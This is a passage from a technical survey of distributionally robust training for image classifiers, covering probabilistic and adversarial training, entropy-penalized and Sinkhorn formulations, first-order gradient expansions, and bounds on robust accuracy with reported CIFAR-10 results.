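Their experiments on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, support the claim about accuracy. The adversarial training in this comparison uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the permitted region if a step leaves it.

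| Training method | Unaltered images | Average under noise | Images passing at $\rho=0.01$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained network loses almost no accuracy on unaltered images and does best under noise. An actual attack achieved an error of 99.29%, so the network's pointwise adversarial error is at least that high. Because $R_p(\varepsilon)\ge R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$, its robust accuracy over a Wasserstein ball of radius 8/255 is below 1% at every order $p$. High accuracy under random noise therefore does not guarantee low distributional risk.

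The advantage over adversarial training may be smaller than this table suggests. Bungert and colleagues reran the original method with the published code and settings, averaging three runs and selecting models by their accuracy on unaltered images. They trained with four values of $\rho$, and between 70.0% and 81.6% of images passed at $\rho=0.01$. The highest figure is seven points below the original result and slightly below the 82.32% for adversarial training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Robey and colleagues found almost no difference at $\rho=0.01$, with 98.54% of images passing after probabilistic training and 98.34% after adversarial training. Under attack, the probabilistically trained network scored 26.03% and the adversarially trained network 94.45%.

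Both groups estimated the tail criterion from 100 noisy versions per image, which leaves some uncertainty at small $\rho$. At $\rho=0.01$, an image passes if the network gets at most one version wrong. An image with a true error probability of 3% should fail, but it would pass about 19% of the time. Plain sampling needs many more draws to check much smaller error probabilities. Zhao describes rare-event simulation methods that need fewer draws because they reach the failure region in stages.

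The other argument for random noise is that training with it takes less computation. Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each image at every step, and for a deep network the gradient-based searches used in training may miss the worst one. Probabilistic training draws perturbations at random, and its inner problem for each image is a convex minimization over a single number. Robey and colleagues describe the reduction in computation as considerable. Some of that reduction is lost when the noise must be fitted instead of assumed known. For one network on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues needed 4 seconds to evaluate the fitted noise, compared with 30 seconds for AutoAttack, but fitting the noise first took 50 passes through the training data at about 69 seconds each, or nearly an hour.

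*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, covering 229 networks on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, with little or no extra computation. It also improved adversarial robustness more than those methods did. The noise-based methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. A hybrid method, which trains on the perturbation at the centre of the widest region of errors instead of the one with the highest loss, combined the strengths of both but took longer to train.

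## Adversaries whose perturbations are partly random

An adversary who can choose any noise within a limit will put all the probability on the worst perturbation, so nothing is random. Some randomness remains if the adversary is penalized for departing from a reference kernel $m_x$, such as uniform noise. The adversary then chooses a kernel $q_x$ to maximize the average loss under $q_x$ minus a penalty for the difference between $q_x$ and $m_x$.

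### An entropy penalty

Suppose the penalty is $\eta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the chosen noise from the reference. An input $x$ with label $y$ then contributes

$$V_\eta(x,y)=\sup_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}[\ell(x',y)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,m_x)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Z=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m_x}[e^{\ell(x',y)/\eta}]$, and let $q^*$ be the noise whose density relative to $m_x$ is $e^{\ell(x',y)/\eta}/Z$. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every $q$,

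$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,m_x)=\eta\log Z-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*).$$

The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $q=q^*$. The adversary therefore does best with $q^*$, and

$$V_\eta(x,y)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m_x}\big[e^{\ell(x',y)/\eta}\big].$$

The value tends to the average loss under the reference noise as $\eta$ grows, because $e^{\ell/\eta}$ is then close to $1+\ell/\eta$, and to the worst loss as $\eta$ shrinks, because the largest losses then dominate the expectation.

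Under zero-one loss, the value depends on the reference noise only through the fraction $t$ of it that causes an error, and equals $\eta\log(1-t+te^{1/\eta})$. For $t=0.1$, this gives the following.

| $\eta$ | Error rate under the chosen noise | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Near zero | 100% | 0 | 1 |

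The value includes the penalty, so it is not an error rate. At $\eta=0.05$ the adversary's noise causes an error almost every time, and the value is below 1 only because of the penalty. Because $\eta$ is in the same units as the loss, $\eta=1$ gives a weak adversary under zero-one loss but not under cross-entropy, which can reach 10 or more on a confident mistake.

### A cap on the density

Alternatively, the adversary pays nothing but may not make any perturbation more than $1/\rho$ times as likely as it is under the reference noise. The best choice is then to put density $1/\rho$ on the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations and zero on the rest. The value is the average loss over that worst fraction, which is the conditional value at risk. (The earlier use of this quantity averaged the shortest distances across inputs. Here it averages the largest losses across perturbations of one input.)

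Under zero-one loss, the value is $\min\{t/\rho,1\}$. For the classifier on a line, distances to an error are uniform on $[0,1]$. With noise uniform on $[-0.08,0.08]$ and $\rho=0.1$, inputs closer than 0.064 to an error count in full and contribute 6.4%. Inputs between 0.064 and 0.08 away count half on average and contribute 0.8%, so the total is 7.2%.

Because of the density cap, the conditional value at risk, which Robey and colleagues use in training, is also a distributional risk. Every permitted kernel turns $P$ into a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so this risk is the largest average loss over part of that ball and can't exceed $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)$. It also has a theoretical advantage over the tail criterion. Bungert and colleagues note that $\min\{t/\rho,1\}$ is the smallest concave function on or above that criterion's jump from 0 to 1, and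 they use its concavity to prove that a best classifier exists. For the tail criterion, they could prove this only by allowing classifiers to give fractional answers.

### One family, with the noise and the penalty left open

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, put both adversaries into one framework. They start from the $W_\infty$ problem and subtract $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{m_x}[\phi(dq_x/dm_x)]$, averaged over inputs, where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Entropy corresponds to $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$. For the density cap, $\phi$ is zero up to $1/\rho$ and infinite beyond. They prove that the resulting risk equals

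$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\mu}\Big\{\mu+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim m_x}\big[(\eta\phi)^*(\ell(x',y)-\mu)\big]\Big\}\Big],\qquad (\eta\phi)^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\eta\phi(t)\}.$$

The worst loss near each input has given way to an expectation under the reference noise and a minimization over one number.

As $\eta$ falls to zero, this risk tends to the pointwise adversarial risk for entropy and several other penalties. It does not for the density cap, because that penalty is always zero or infinite and multiplying it by $\eta$ changes nothing. To reach the limit in that case, one has to shrink $\rho$ instead. With continuous noise, errors on a set of zero volume do not affect any member of the family.

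So a single family contains the noise-averaged risk and, for continuous losses, the pointwise adversarial risk. The ordinary risk is not at its lower end, because these scores, like the tail criterion, are lenient towards misclassified inputs. Recovering the ordinary risk requires shrinking the reference noise itself.

The dimension strongly affects how far a given setting moves from one end to the other. The table applies the formulas to the uniform-distance classifier with noise of radius 0.08, on a line and in 3,072 dimensions with a flat boundary.

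| Adversary | On a line | In 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise average) | 2% | 0.06% |
| Entropy penalty, $\eta=1$ | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| Entropy penalty, $\eta=0.2$ | 5.4% | 0.20% |
| Density cap, $\rho=0.1$ | 7.2% | 0.25% |
| Entropy penalty, $\eta=0.05$ | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| Pointwise | 8% | 8% |

The moderate settings cover most of the gap between the noise average and the worst case on a line, but in 3,072 dimensions they barely raise the value above the noise average. For an input at distance 0.04 from the boundary, errors fill only about one part in $10^{194}$ of the noise ball. The entropy value stays near zero until $\eta$ drops to about 0.002, and a density cap would need a $\rho$ of around $10^{-194}$ to give a value well above zero. Setting $\eta=0.05$ therefore gives nothing close to adversarial robustness in this example. A smooth surrogate loss reduces the problem because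 it starts to rise before the boundary.

The value also depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the classifier errs on one in 10,000 noisy versions of an input, and take $\eta=0.05$. With the entropy penalty, the value is 0.54. With the quadratic penalty $\phi(s)=\tfrac12(s^2-1)$, it is the average loss plus the variance of the loss divided by $2\eta$ (as long as $\eta\ge t$), which comes to 0.001. Wang, Gao and Xie recommend either penalty because both give a flexible worst-case distribution and the quadratic one is numerically steadier at small $\eta$. These reasons don't determine how much a one-in-10,000 error should count, so the user has to decide that, along with the reference noise.

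### Sampling in place of a search

These risks are attractive in practice because random perturbations are easy to sample, whereas finding the worst perturbation of an image is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation. For the entropy penalty, one draws perturbations from $m_x$, weights each in proportion to $e^{\ell/\eta}$, and trains with the weighted gradients.

On average, the logarithm of a sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average. With $t=0.1$ and ten draws, there is a 35% chance of seeing no errors, in which case the estimate is zero whatever $\eta$ is. More draws reduce this bias but require more computation. Wang, Gao and Xie use a multilevel estimator, which usually takes few draws, occasionally takes many, and reweights the results so that its average is the same as if it always took the maximum number. With a maximum of 128 draws per image, it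 takes about four on average.

They tested the entropy version on MNIST and two similar sets of small greyscale images, with a radius of 0.45 and $\eta=0.9$. It had a lower error rate than ordinary training and two gradient-based forms of adversarial training, under both random noise and attack, and the advantage was clearest for large perturbations. But the attack took only 15 gradient steps, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap. Small greyscale images are also very different from the settings in which adversarial training struggles most.

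### Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimization

Entropy can also go into the transport distance itself. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with

$$S_\kappa(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(x,x')]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\,P\otimes\nu)\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over transport plans from $P$ to $Q$, $c$ is the transport cost and $\nu$ is a reference measure on the inputs, such as ordinary volume. The entropy term makes it expensive to send an input's mass to a single destination. The ball consists of all $Q$ with $S_\kappa(P,Q)\le B$, and labels stay fixed as before.

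Put a price $\lambda$ on the budget, as in the duality theorem for Wasserstein balls. Each input then poses the entropy problem already solved above, with $\ell-\lambda c$ in place of the loss and $\lambda\kappa$ in place of $\eta$. The worst-case risk is therefore

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda B+\lambda\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\log\int e^{(\ell(x',y)-\lambda c(x,x'))/(\lambda\kappa)}\,d\nu(x')\Big]\Big\}.$$

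If the support of $\nu$ includes every possible input, then as $\kappa$ tends to zero, the logarithm term tends to the supremum of $\ell-\lambda c$, and the formula becomes the Wasserstein dual.

The other limit appears when we combine the transport cost with the entropy. Let $m_x$ be the noise whose density relative to $\nu$ is proportional to $e^{-c(x,x')/\kappa}$. If $c$ is half the squared Euclidean distance and $\nu$ is volume, this is Gaussian noise with variance $\kappa$ in each coordinate. The budget constraint then becomes

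$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_x,m_x)\big]\le\bar B/\kappa,\qquad \bar B=B+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\log\int e^{-c(x,x')/\kappa}\,d\nu(x')\Big].$$

When $\bar B=0$, the adversary has to use the Gaussian noise unchanged, so the risk is the noise-averaged risk. When $\bar B<0$, the ball is empty.

For $\kappa>0$, a Sinkhorn ball limits how far the adversary may depart from Gaussian noise, averaged over inputs. Inputs share this budget, as they do in a Wasserstein ball of finite order. With the squared cost, the family therefore runs from a noise average to the $W_2$ risk of radius $\sqrt{2B}$. Ending at the pointwise adversarial risk instead requires the penalized $W_\infty$ version. The Sinkhorn theorem doesn't cover that version because its transport cost is infinite for distances beyond $\varepsilon$.

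The number $B$ is hard to interpret as a radius. With 3,072 dimensions, a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and volume as the reference measure $\nu$, the ball is empty until $B$ reaches 1.13, although adding the noise has a transport cost of only 0.15. The difference comes from the entropy term, which depends on $\nu$.

A worst-case distribution in a Sinkhorn ball spreads every input's mass smoothly over all possible inputs, while one in a Wasserstein ball around $N$ data points can be supported on just $N+1$ points. Wang, Gao and Xie consider the smooth version more realistic when the true distribution is continuous. This is a good argument for demand or stock returns, but a weaker one for an attacker, who has no reason to choose a smooth distribution.

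Their experiments fit this reading. In a newsvendor problem with 10, 30 or 100 observations from three continuous demand distributions, one of the two Sinkhorn versions (based on absolute or squared distance) always gave the best results on fresh data. Kullback-Leibler balls sometimes did worse than using the sample unchanged. Sinkhorn balls also beat both Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls at choosing portfolios of up to 100 assets.

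They trained linear classifiers on features that a pretrained network had extracted from four image datasets. As perturbations grew, error rates rose more slowly for the Sinkhorn classifiers than for the others, under both gradient attacks and random noise. But they trained the Wasserstein classifiers with a heuristic that they said gave unsatisfactory results, so the comparison partly reflects how hard each risk is to minimize. They also fixed $\lambda$ during training instead of the budget. With $\lambda$ fixed, the Sinkhorn objective is the entropy-penalized risk with $\eta=\lambda\kappa$, and the inputs no longer share a budget.

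*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) argues that sampling methods for the dual have two further drawbacks. Analyses of these methods often assume a bounded loss, which rules out unrestricted cross-entropy, and the methods yield the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Wang instead samples from the worst-case distribution while optimizing the model, so the user obtains both and can use the samples as stress tests.

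### Reweighting inputs instead of randomizing perturbations

A similar-looking construction combines transport and divergence without making the perturbations random. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the adversary change the weights of the data and then move each input. The distance adds up the costs of both steps:

$$D^c(Q,P)=\inf_{P'}\big\{D(P',P)+C(P',Q)\big\},$$

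where $D$ is a divergence, $C$ is the optimal transport cost and $P'$ is the reweighted distribution. If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case risk over a ball of size $B$ is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda B+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac1\lambda\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda c(x,x')\big)\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

In the Sinkhorn formula, the exponential weights apply to perturbations of one input. Here they apply to different inputs, and each input still moves to its worst point. The limit is an ordinary transport ball when the penalty on transport becomes small relative to the penalty on reweighting, and a divergence ball when it becomes large. This family does not include the noise-averaged risk.

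Since the adversary may skip either step, the ball contains both the transport ball and the divergence ball of the same size, so its risk is at least as high as that of either one. Suppose the adversary can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ but no farther, and the pointwise adversarial error is 8%. Allowing it to also reweight the inputs, within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.05, raises the worst-case error to 17.8%, because it gives more weight to the inputs it can turn into errors. Reweighting can also make one class more common, which is impossible in a Wasserstein ball that forbids label changes.

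Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, extend the theory to softer limits on movement. Moves up to $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty, and moving $s$ beyond that carries a penalty of $\psi(s)$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $\psi(s)=\alpha s^2$, the inner supremum exceeds the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ by at most $L^2/(4\alpha\lambda)$. The soft limit therefore behaves like a hard limit at $\varepsilon$ when $\lambda$ is large. They use this to bound the difference between the risk on a sample and the risk on the population.

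Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three existing methods of adversarial training. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's outputs on original and perturbed images. MART does the same but gives more weight to images on which the network is less confident of the right label. UDR replaces the hard limit on perturbations with a soft one. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, without and with reweighting.

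| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.1% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 49.9% |
| MART | 48.2% → 50.6% | 44.8% → 50.2% |
| UDR | 48.4% → 48.6% | 41.9% → 43.8% |

Reweighting helped in all six comparisons and took little extra computation, since it adds at most two numbers to the optimization. The smallest gain, 0.2 points for UDR on CIFAR-10, could be due to chance. Birrell and Ebrahimi ran the UDR baseline themselves but took the TRADES and MART baselines from an earlier paper, so differences between the runs could account for part of the larger gains over TRADES and MART. On unaltered images, accuracy stayed the same in one case and fell by 0.9 to 3 points in the others.

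## Approximations for a small radius

For a deep network, evaluating the duality formula for $R_p(\varepsilon)$ requires a hard search for the worst perturbation of each input. If the loss is smooth and the radius is small, a single gradient computation per input can replace that search.

### The first-order expansion

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove that for every order $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity,

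$$R_p(\varepsilon)=R+\varepsilon\,G_q+o(\varepsilon),\qquad G_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Here $\nabla_x\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the network's weights held fixed. It has one partial derivative for each pixel value. The dual norm $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance. If distance is Euclidean, it is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, it is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The exponent $q$ is 2 when $p = 2$, falls towards 1 as $p$ grows, and rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The term $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to the radius $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

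To see where the formula comes from, let the adversary move an input by a distance $s$, which may differ from input to input. Write $g$ for the input's gradient norm. In the best direction, the loss rises by about $sg$. The adversary then only has to choose the distances, maximizing $\mathbb{E}[sg]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[s^p]\le\varepsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[sg]\le\big(\mathbb{E}[s^p]\big)^{1/p}\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q}\le\varepsilon\,G_q,$$

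and the adversary reaches this limit by choosing $s=\varepsilon\,(g/G_q)^{q-1}$.

The error comes from the curvature of the loss. Suppose the straight-line approximation is off by at most $Cs^2/2$ for a move of length $s$. For $p\ge2$, the average of $s^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the expansion is off by at most $C\varepsilon^2/2$. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, prove an error bound of this order for all $p$ from 2 to infinity. For $p<2$, the error can be larger. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, put all the data at 0 on the half-line and take the loss $x^p$ with $1<p<2$. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the expansion predicts no increase, but the risk is exactly $\varepsilon^p$.

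Two of the conditions matter for images. Bartl and colleagues assume that the boundary of the input space has probability zero. But photographs often contain fully black or fully white pixels, which can change in only one direction, so the formula may count moves the adversary can't make and overstate the slope. The theorem also assumes a continuous gradient, but networks with ReLU activations have kinks where the gradient jumps. Gao and colleagues extend the expansion to losses with kinks. For $p=\infty$, a kink affects only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of it, and it changes the loss of each by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. If the data have a bounded density near the kinks, the share of affected inputs is also of order $\varepsilon$, so the extra error is of order $\varepsilon^2$.

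### Two inputs with different gradients

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs with gradient norms 1 and 3. At $p=\infty$, both inputs move the full distance $\varepsilon$, and the slope of the risk is the average gradient norm, $(1+3)/2=2$. At $p=2$, the slope is the root mean square of the gradient norms, $\sqrt{(1+9)/2}\approx 2.24$.

| Order $p$ | Slope $G_q$ | Move of the input with norm 1 | Move of the input with norm 3 |
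|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 2 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | 2.08 | $0.78\varepsilon$ | $1.13\varepsilon$ |
| 2 | 2.24 | $0.45\varepsilon$ | $1.34\varepsilon$ |
| 1.5 | 2.41 | $0.17\varepsilon$ | $1.55\varepsilon$ |

The order-2 adversary moves each input in proportion to its gradient norm. These moves stay within the budget because the average of $0.45^2$ and $1.34^2$ is 1. The extra flexibility raises the slope by only 12% here, but it would matter more if a few inputs had much larger gradients than the rest. If one input in a hundred had a gradient norm of 100 and the others had norm 1, the slope would be about 2 at $p=\infty$ and about 10 at order 2.

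### Why order 1 is different

As $p$ falls to 1, $G_q$ tends to the largest gradient norm, which is 3 in the example. The true slope at order 1 can be larger, because moving a sliver of mass a long way can cost as little as moving a lot of mass a little way. The adversary therefore looks for the move that gains the most loss per unit of distance, however long that move is:

$$K=\sup_{(x,y),\,x'}\frac{\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)}{\|x'-x\|},$$

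where $(x,y)$ ranges over the data and $x'$ over all inputs. If the loss in the two-input example rises by 10 at a point two units away from one of the inputs, $K$ is at least 5. For a finite dataset in which some move of positive length attains $K$, the risk is exactly $R+K\varepsilon$ until the adversary has moved all the mass of that input. The gradients at the data points don't determine this slope.

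If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance anywhere, then $K\le L$, which again gives $R_1(\varepsilon)\le R+L\varepsilon$. Kuhn and colleagues derive a two-sided version from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. By this theorem, $W_1(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between a function's averages under $P$ and $Q$, over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Applying it to $\ell/L$ shows that the average loss under every distribution in the ball is within $L\varepsilon$ of the ordinary risk.

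Gao and colleagues prove that the upper bound is exact when inputs are unbounded and the loss keeps rising at the rate $L$ far from the data, as the hinge loss of a linear classifier does. On bounded inputs, the bound can be far too high. In one of their examples, inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the loss is $\max\{0,\,1-\theta(1-x)\}^2$, whose steepest slope is $2\theta$, at $x=1$. The order-1 adversary moves every input within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of 1 to that endpoint. At $\theta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this increases the average loss by 0.167, while the bound is 0.4. As $\theta$ grows, the loss approaches a jump from 0 to 1 and the increase approaches $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}=0.2$, but the bound grows without limit.

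### The fast gradient sign method

The expansion also describes an attack, because it fixes how far and in which direction to move each input. At $p=\infty$ the exponent $q-1$ is zero, so every input moves the same distance. If distance means the largest change to any pixel value, the loss rises fastest when every value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own partial derivative:

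$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced before anyone connected it with Wasserstein balls. Tiny changes to the input can raise the loss a lot because their effects add up. If each of the 3,072 partial derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01, changing every value by 1/255 raises the loss by about $3072\times0.01/255=0.12$.

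Bai and colleagues use the corresponding step for other orders and distances. At order 2 with Euclidean distance, each image moves along its gradient by a distance of $\varepsilon$ times the ratio of its gradient norm to the root mean square of all the gradient norms. Repeating this with smaller steps gives a version of projected gradient descent that keeps the perturbed dataset as a whole inside the ball.

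### Gradient penalties in training

Replacing the worst-case risk with its expansion turns robust training into minimizing $R+\varepsilon G_q$ over the network's weights, which is ordinary training with the penalty $\varepsilon G_q$. García Trillos and García Trillos note that at $p=\infty$ this penalizes the average gradient norm, and that several earlier papers had proposed such penalties or close relatives. Because this penalty is an average over examples, a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. At $p=2$ the penalty is the square root of an average, so each example's contribution depends on the gradient norms of all the others.

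*Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) justifies the penalty for bounded inputs. It calls bounded inputs realistic because computers store grey levels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the gradient changes by at most a constant times the $k$-th power of the distance between inputs, with $0<k\le1$ and $p>1+k$, the paper proves that the approximation has an error of order $\varepsilon^{1+k}$. The proof assumes that the average gradient norm stays above a fixed positive number, although the penalty pushes that norm down.

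At small radii, robust training often lowers the robust risk only slightly compared with ordinary training. Bartl and colleagues prove that, to first order in $\varepsilon$, the lowest achievable robust risk equals the robust risk of the best ordinary minimizer. The ordinary risk is flat around its minimum, so changing the weights by an amount of order $\varepsilon$ raises it by only about $\varepsilon^2$. The same change can reduce $G_q$ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, but $G_q$ is multiplied by $\varepsilon$ in the robust risk, so the benefit is also of order $\varepsilon^2$. If several sets of weights minimize the ordinary risk, their robust risks can differ to first order, and the set with the smallest $G_q$ is best. This case is more relevant to large networks, which can often fit the same data in many ways.

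The penalty can also miss a weakness, because it depends only on gradients at the data points. Suppose the only data point is 0 and the loss is $1-\cos(100x)$. Both the loss and its slope are zero there, so the penalty is zero, but moving the point by 0.031 raises the loss to 2. The error bound $C\varepsilon^2/2$ includes the curvature, here $C=10{,}000$, so it falls below 0.01 only for radii under 0.0014. Flattening the loss at the training images therefore gives no protection at a fixed radius unless the loss also stays flat nearby.

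### Zero-one loss rises faster

The zero-one loss has zero gradient at almost every input, so the expansion would wrongly predict no rise in the error rate. For the classifier whose distances to an error are uniform on $[0,1]$, the $W_1$ error is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which has infinite slope at $\varepsilon = 0$. The error is 14% at radius 0.01 and 1.4% at radius 0.0001, so shrinking the radius a hundredfold reduces the error only tenfold.

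How fast the error rises depends on how densely the data lie around the decision boundary. Suppose that a share of about $\gamma r$ of the inputs is correctly classified and lies within $r$ of an error, for small $r$. The greedy calculation for the uniform-distance classifier then carries over and gives

$$R_p(\varepsilon)-R\approx\big((p+1)(\gamma\varepsilon)^p\big)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

At order 1 the rise is $\sqrt{2\gamma\varepsilon}$, at order 2 it is $(3\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, and as $p$ tends to infinity it approaches $\gamma\varepsilon$. For every finite order, the rise therefore has infinite slope at zero radius if $\gamma > 0$. Minimizing the worst-case error at a small radius balances ordinary errors against the density of data at the boundary. It favours boundaries that run through regions with little data, whereas the penalty for a smooth loss depends on gradients over the whole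 dataset.

On a finite dataset with margin $\eta$, the error at first rises by only $(\varepsilon/\eta)^p$, so its slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is $1/\eta$ for $p=1$ and zero for $p=2$. With 10,000 equally weighted images and $\eta=0.0001$, this holds only up to a $W_2$ radius of one millionth. Once the adversary can move many inputs, the formula with $\gamma$ applies.

The two growth rates require different radii. An average over $n$ examples typically has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. For a smooth loss, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ raises the risk by a similar amount, and Gao and colleagues use that scaling in much of their analysis. Under zero-one loss with $\gamma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, a $W_1$ radius of $1/\sqrt n=0.01$ would raise the error by 14 percentage points, and a radius of 0.00005 is enough to raise it by one point. To match the sampling error for this loss, the radius must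 shrink like $1/n$ at order 1 and like $n^{-3/4}$ at order 2.

### A first-order bound on robust accuracy

Bai and colleagues use the smooth expansion to estimate robust accuracy, which is defined by the zero-one loss. Let $A$ be the ordinary accuracy and $A_\varepsilon$ the robust accuracy. Let $\ell_{\text{right}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average surrogate losses on images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly before the attack. Their bound is equivalent to

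$$A-A_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{R_p(\varepsilon)-R}{\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}}+o(\varepsilon)\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon\,G_q}{\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}}+o(\varepsilon),$$

where the risks on the right are those of the surrogate loss. The idea is that every new error replaces a typical low loss by a typical high one, so a limited rise in the average loss leaves room for only a limited number of new errors. For example, suppose a network is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on correct images and 2.2 on incorrect ones. If the attack raises the average loss by 0.1, accuracy falls by at most $0.1/2$, or five points, to 85%.

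This reasoning fails if the adversary can cause errors with small perturbations. An image pushed barely across the boundary between two classes has a cross-entropy of only about 0.69, well below 2.2, and its loss may already have been close to 0.69 before the attack. Bai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for every distribution in the ball, the correctly classified images stay close to the original correctly classified ones and the misclassified images stay close to the original misclassified ones, with distances negligible relative to $\varepsilon$. They interpret this to mean that the classes are well separated, so small attacks rarely succeed. Taken literally, the condition is much stronger. Shifting every image by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction gives a distribution in the ball, but it generally moves the correctly classified group by about $\varepsilon$, which is not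 negligible.

Without the assumption, the bound can fail at arbitrarily small radii. For the uniform-distance classifier at order 2, the loss of accuracy is 6.7 times the radius at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 31 times at $\varepsilon=0.0001$. This ratio keeps growing as the radius shrinks, so no bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ can hold. The bound is therefore better treated as an estimate that needs checking on real networks.

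Bai and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10 with networks from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by accuracy under pointwise attack. They used 60 networks trained to withstand perturbations measured by the largest pixel change and 20 trained to withstand perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. For each network, they took the lower of two first-order estimates of robust accuracy. One extrapolates the loss linearly, and the other uses the loss after a single attack step. The accuracy after that step is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can't exceed the accuracy under any particular attack.

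The main advantage is speed. The table gives the seconds needed for a batch of 100 images under a pointwise attack of size 8/255, averaged over networks with the same architecture.

| Architecture | Both first-order bounds | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.52 | 197 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 175 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 271 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.55 | 401 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 0.53 | 456 |
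| WideResNet-70-16 | 1.46 | 2,369 |

The bounds are about 360 to 1,600 times faster to compute. Bai and colleagues found the lower bound reliable for small perturbations, but at 8/255 it exceeded the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks. The bound was invalid in those cases, because AutoAttack had found perturbations that reduced the accuracy below it. They attribute the failure to the loss rising faster than linearly at this size. Accuracy can also fall faster than linearly. For one network, it dropped by 6.7 points at 2/255, 14.8 at 4/255 and, under the stronger AutoAttack, 37.8 at 8/255.

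Bai and colleagues also tried replacing the first-order estimate of the loss with the loss after an attack of 5 or 50 steps, which takes 5 or 50 times as long to compute as the one-step bound. More steps make the estimate more accurate, but any attack may miss the worst distribution and so underestimate the worst-case loss and overestimate the accuracy. For $W_2$ balls, they used smaller radii because the adversary is stronger, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds varied widely between networks.

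## Attacks that measure the risk of trained networks

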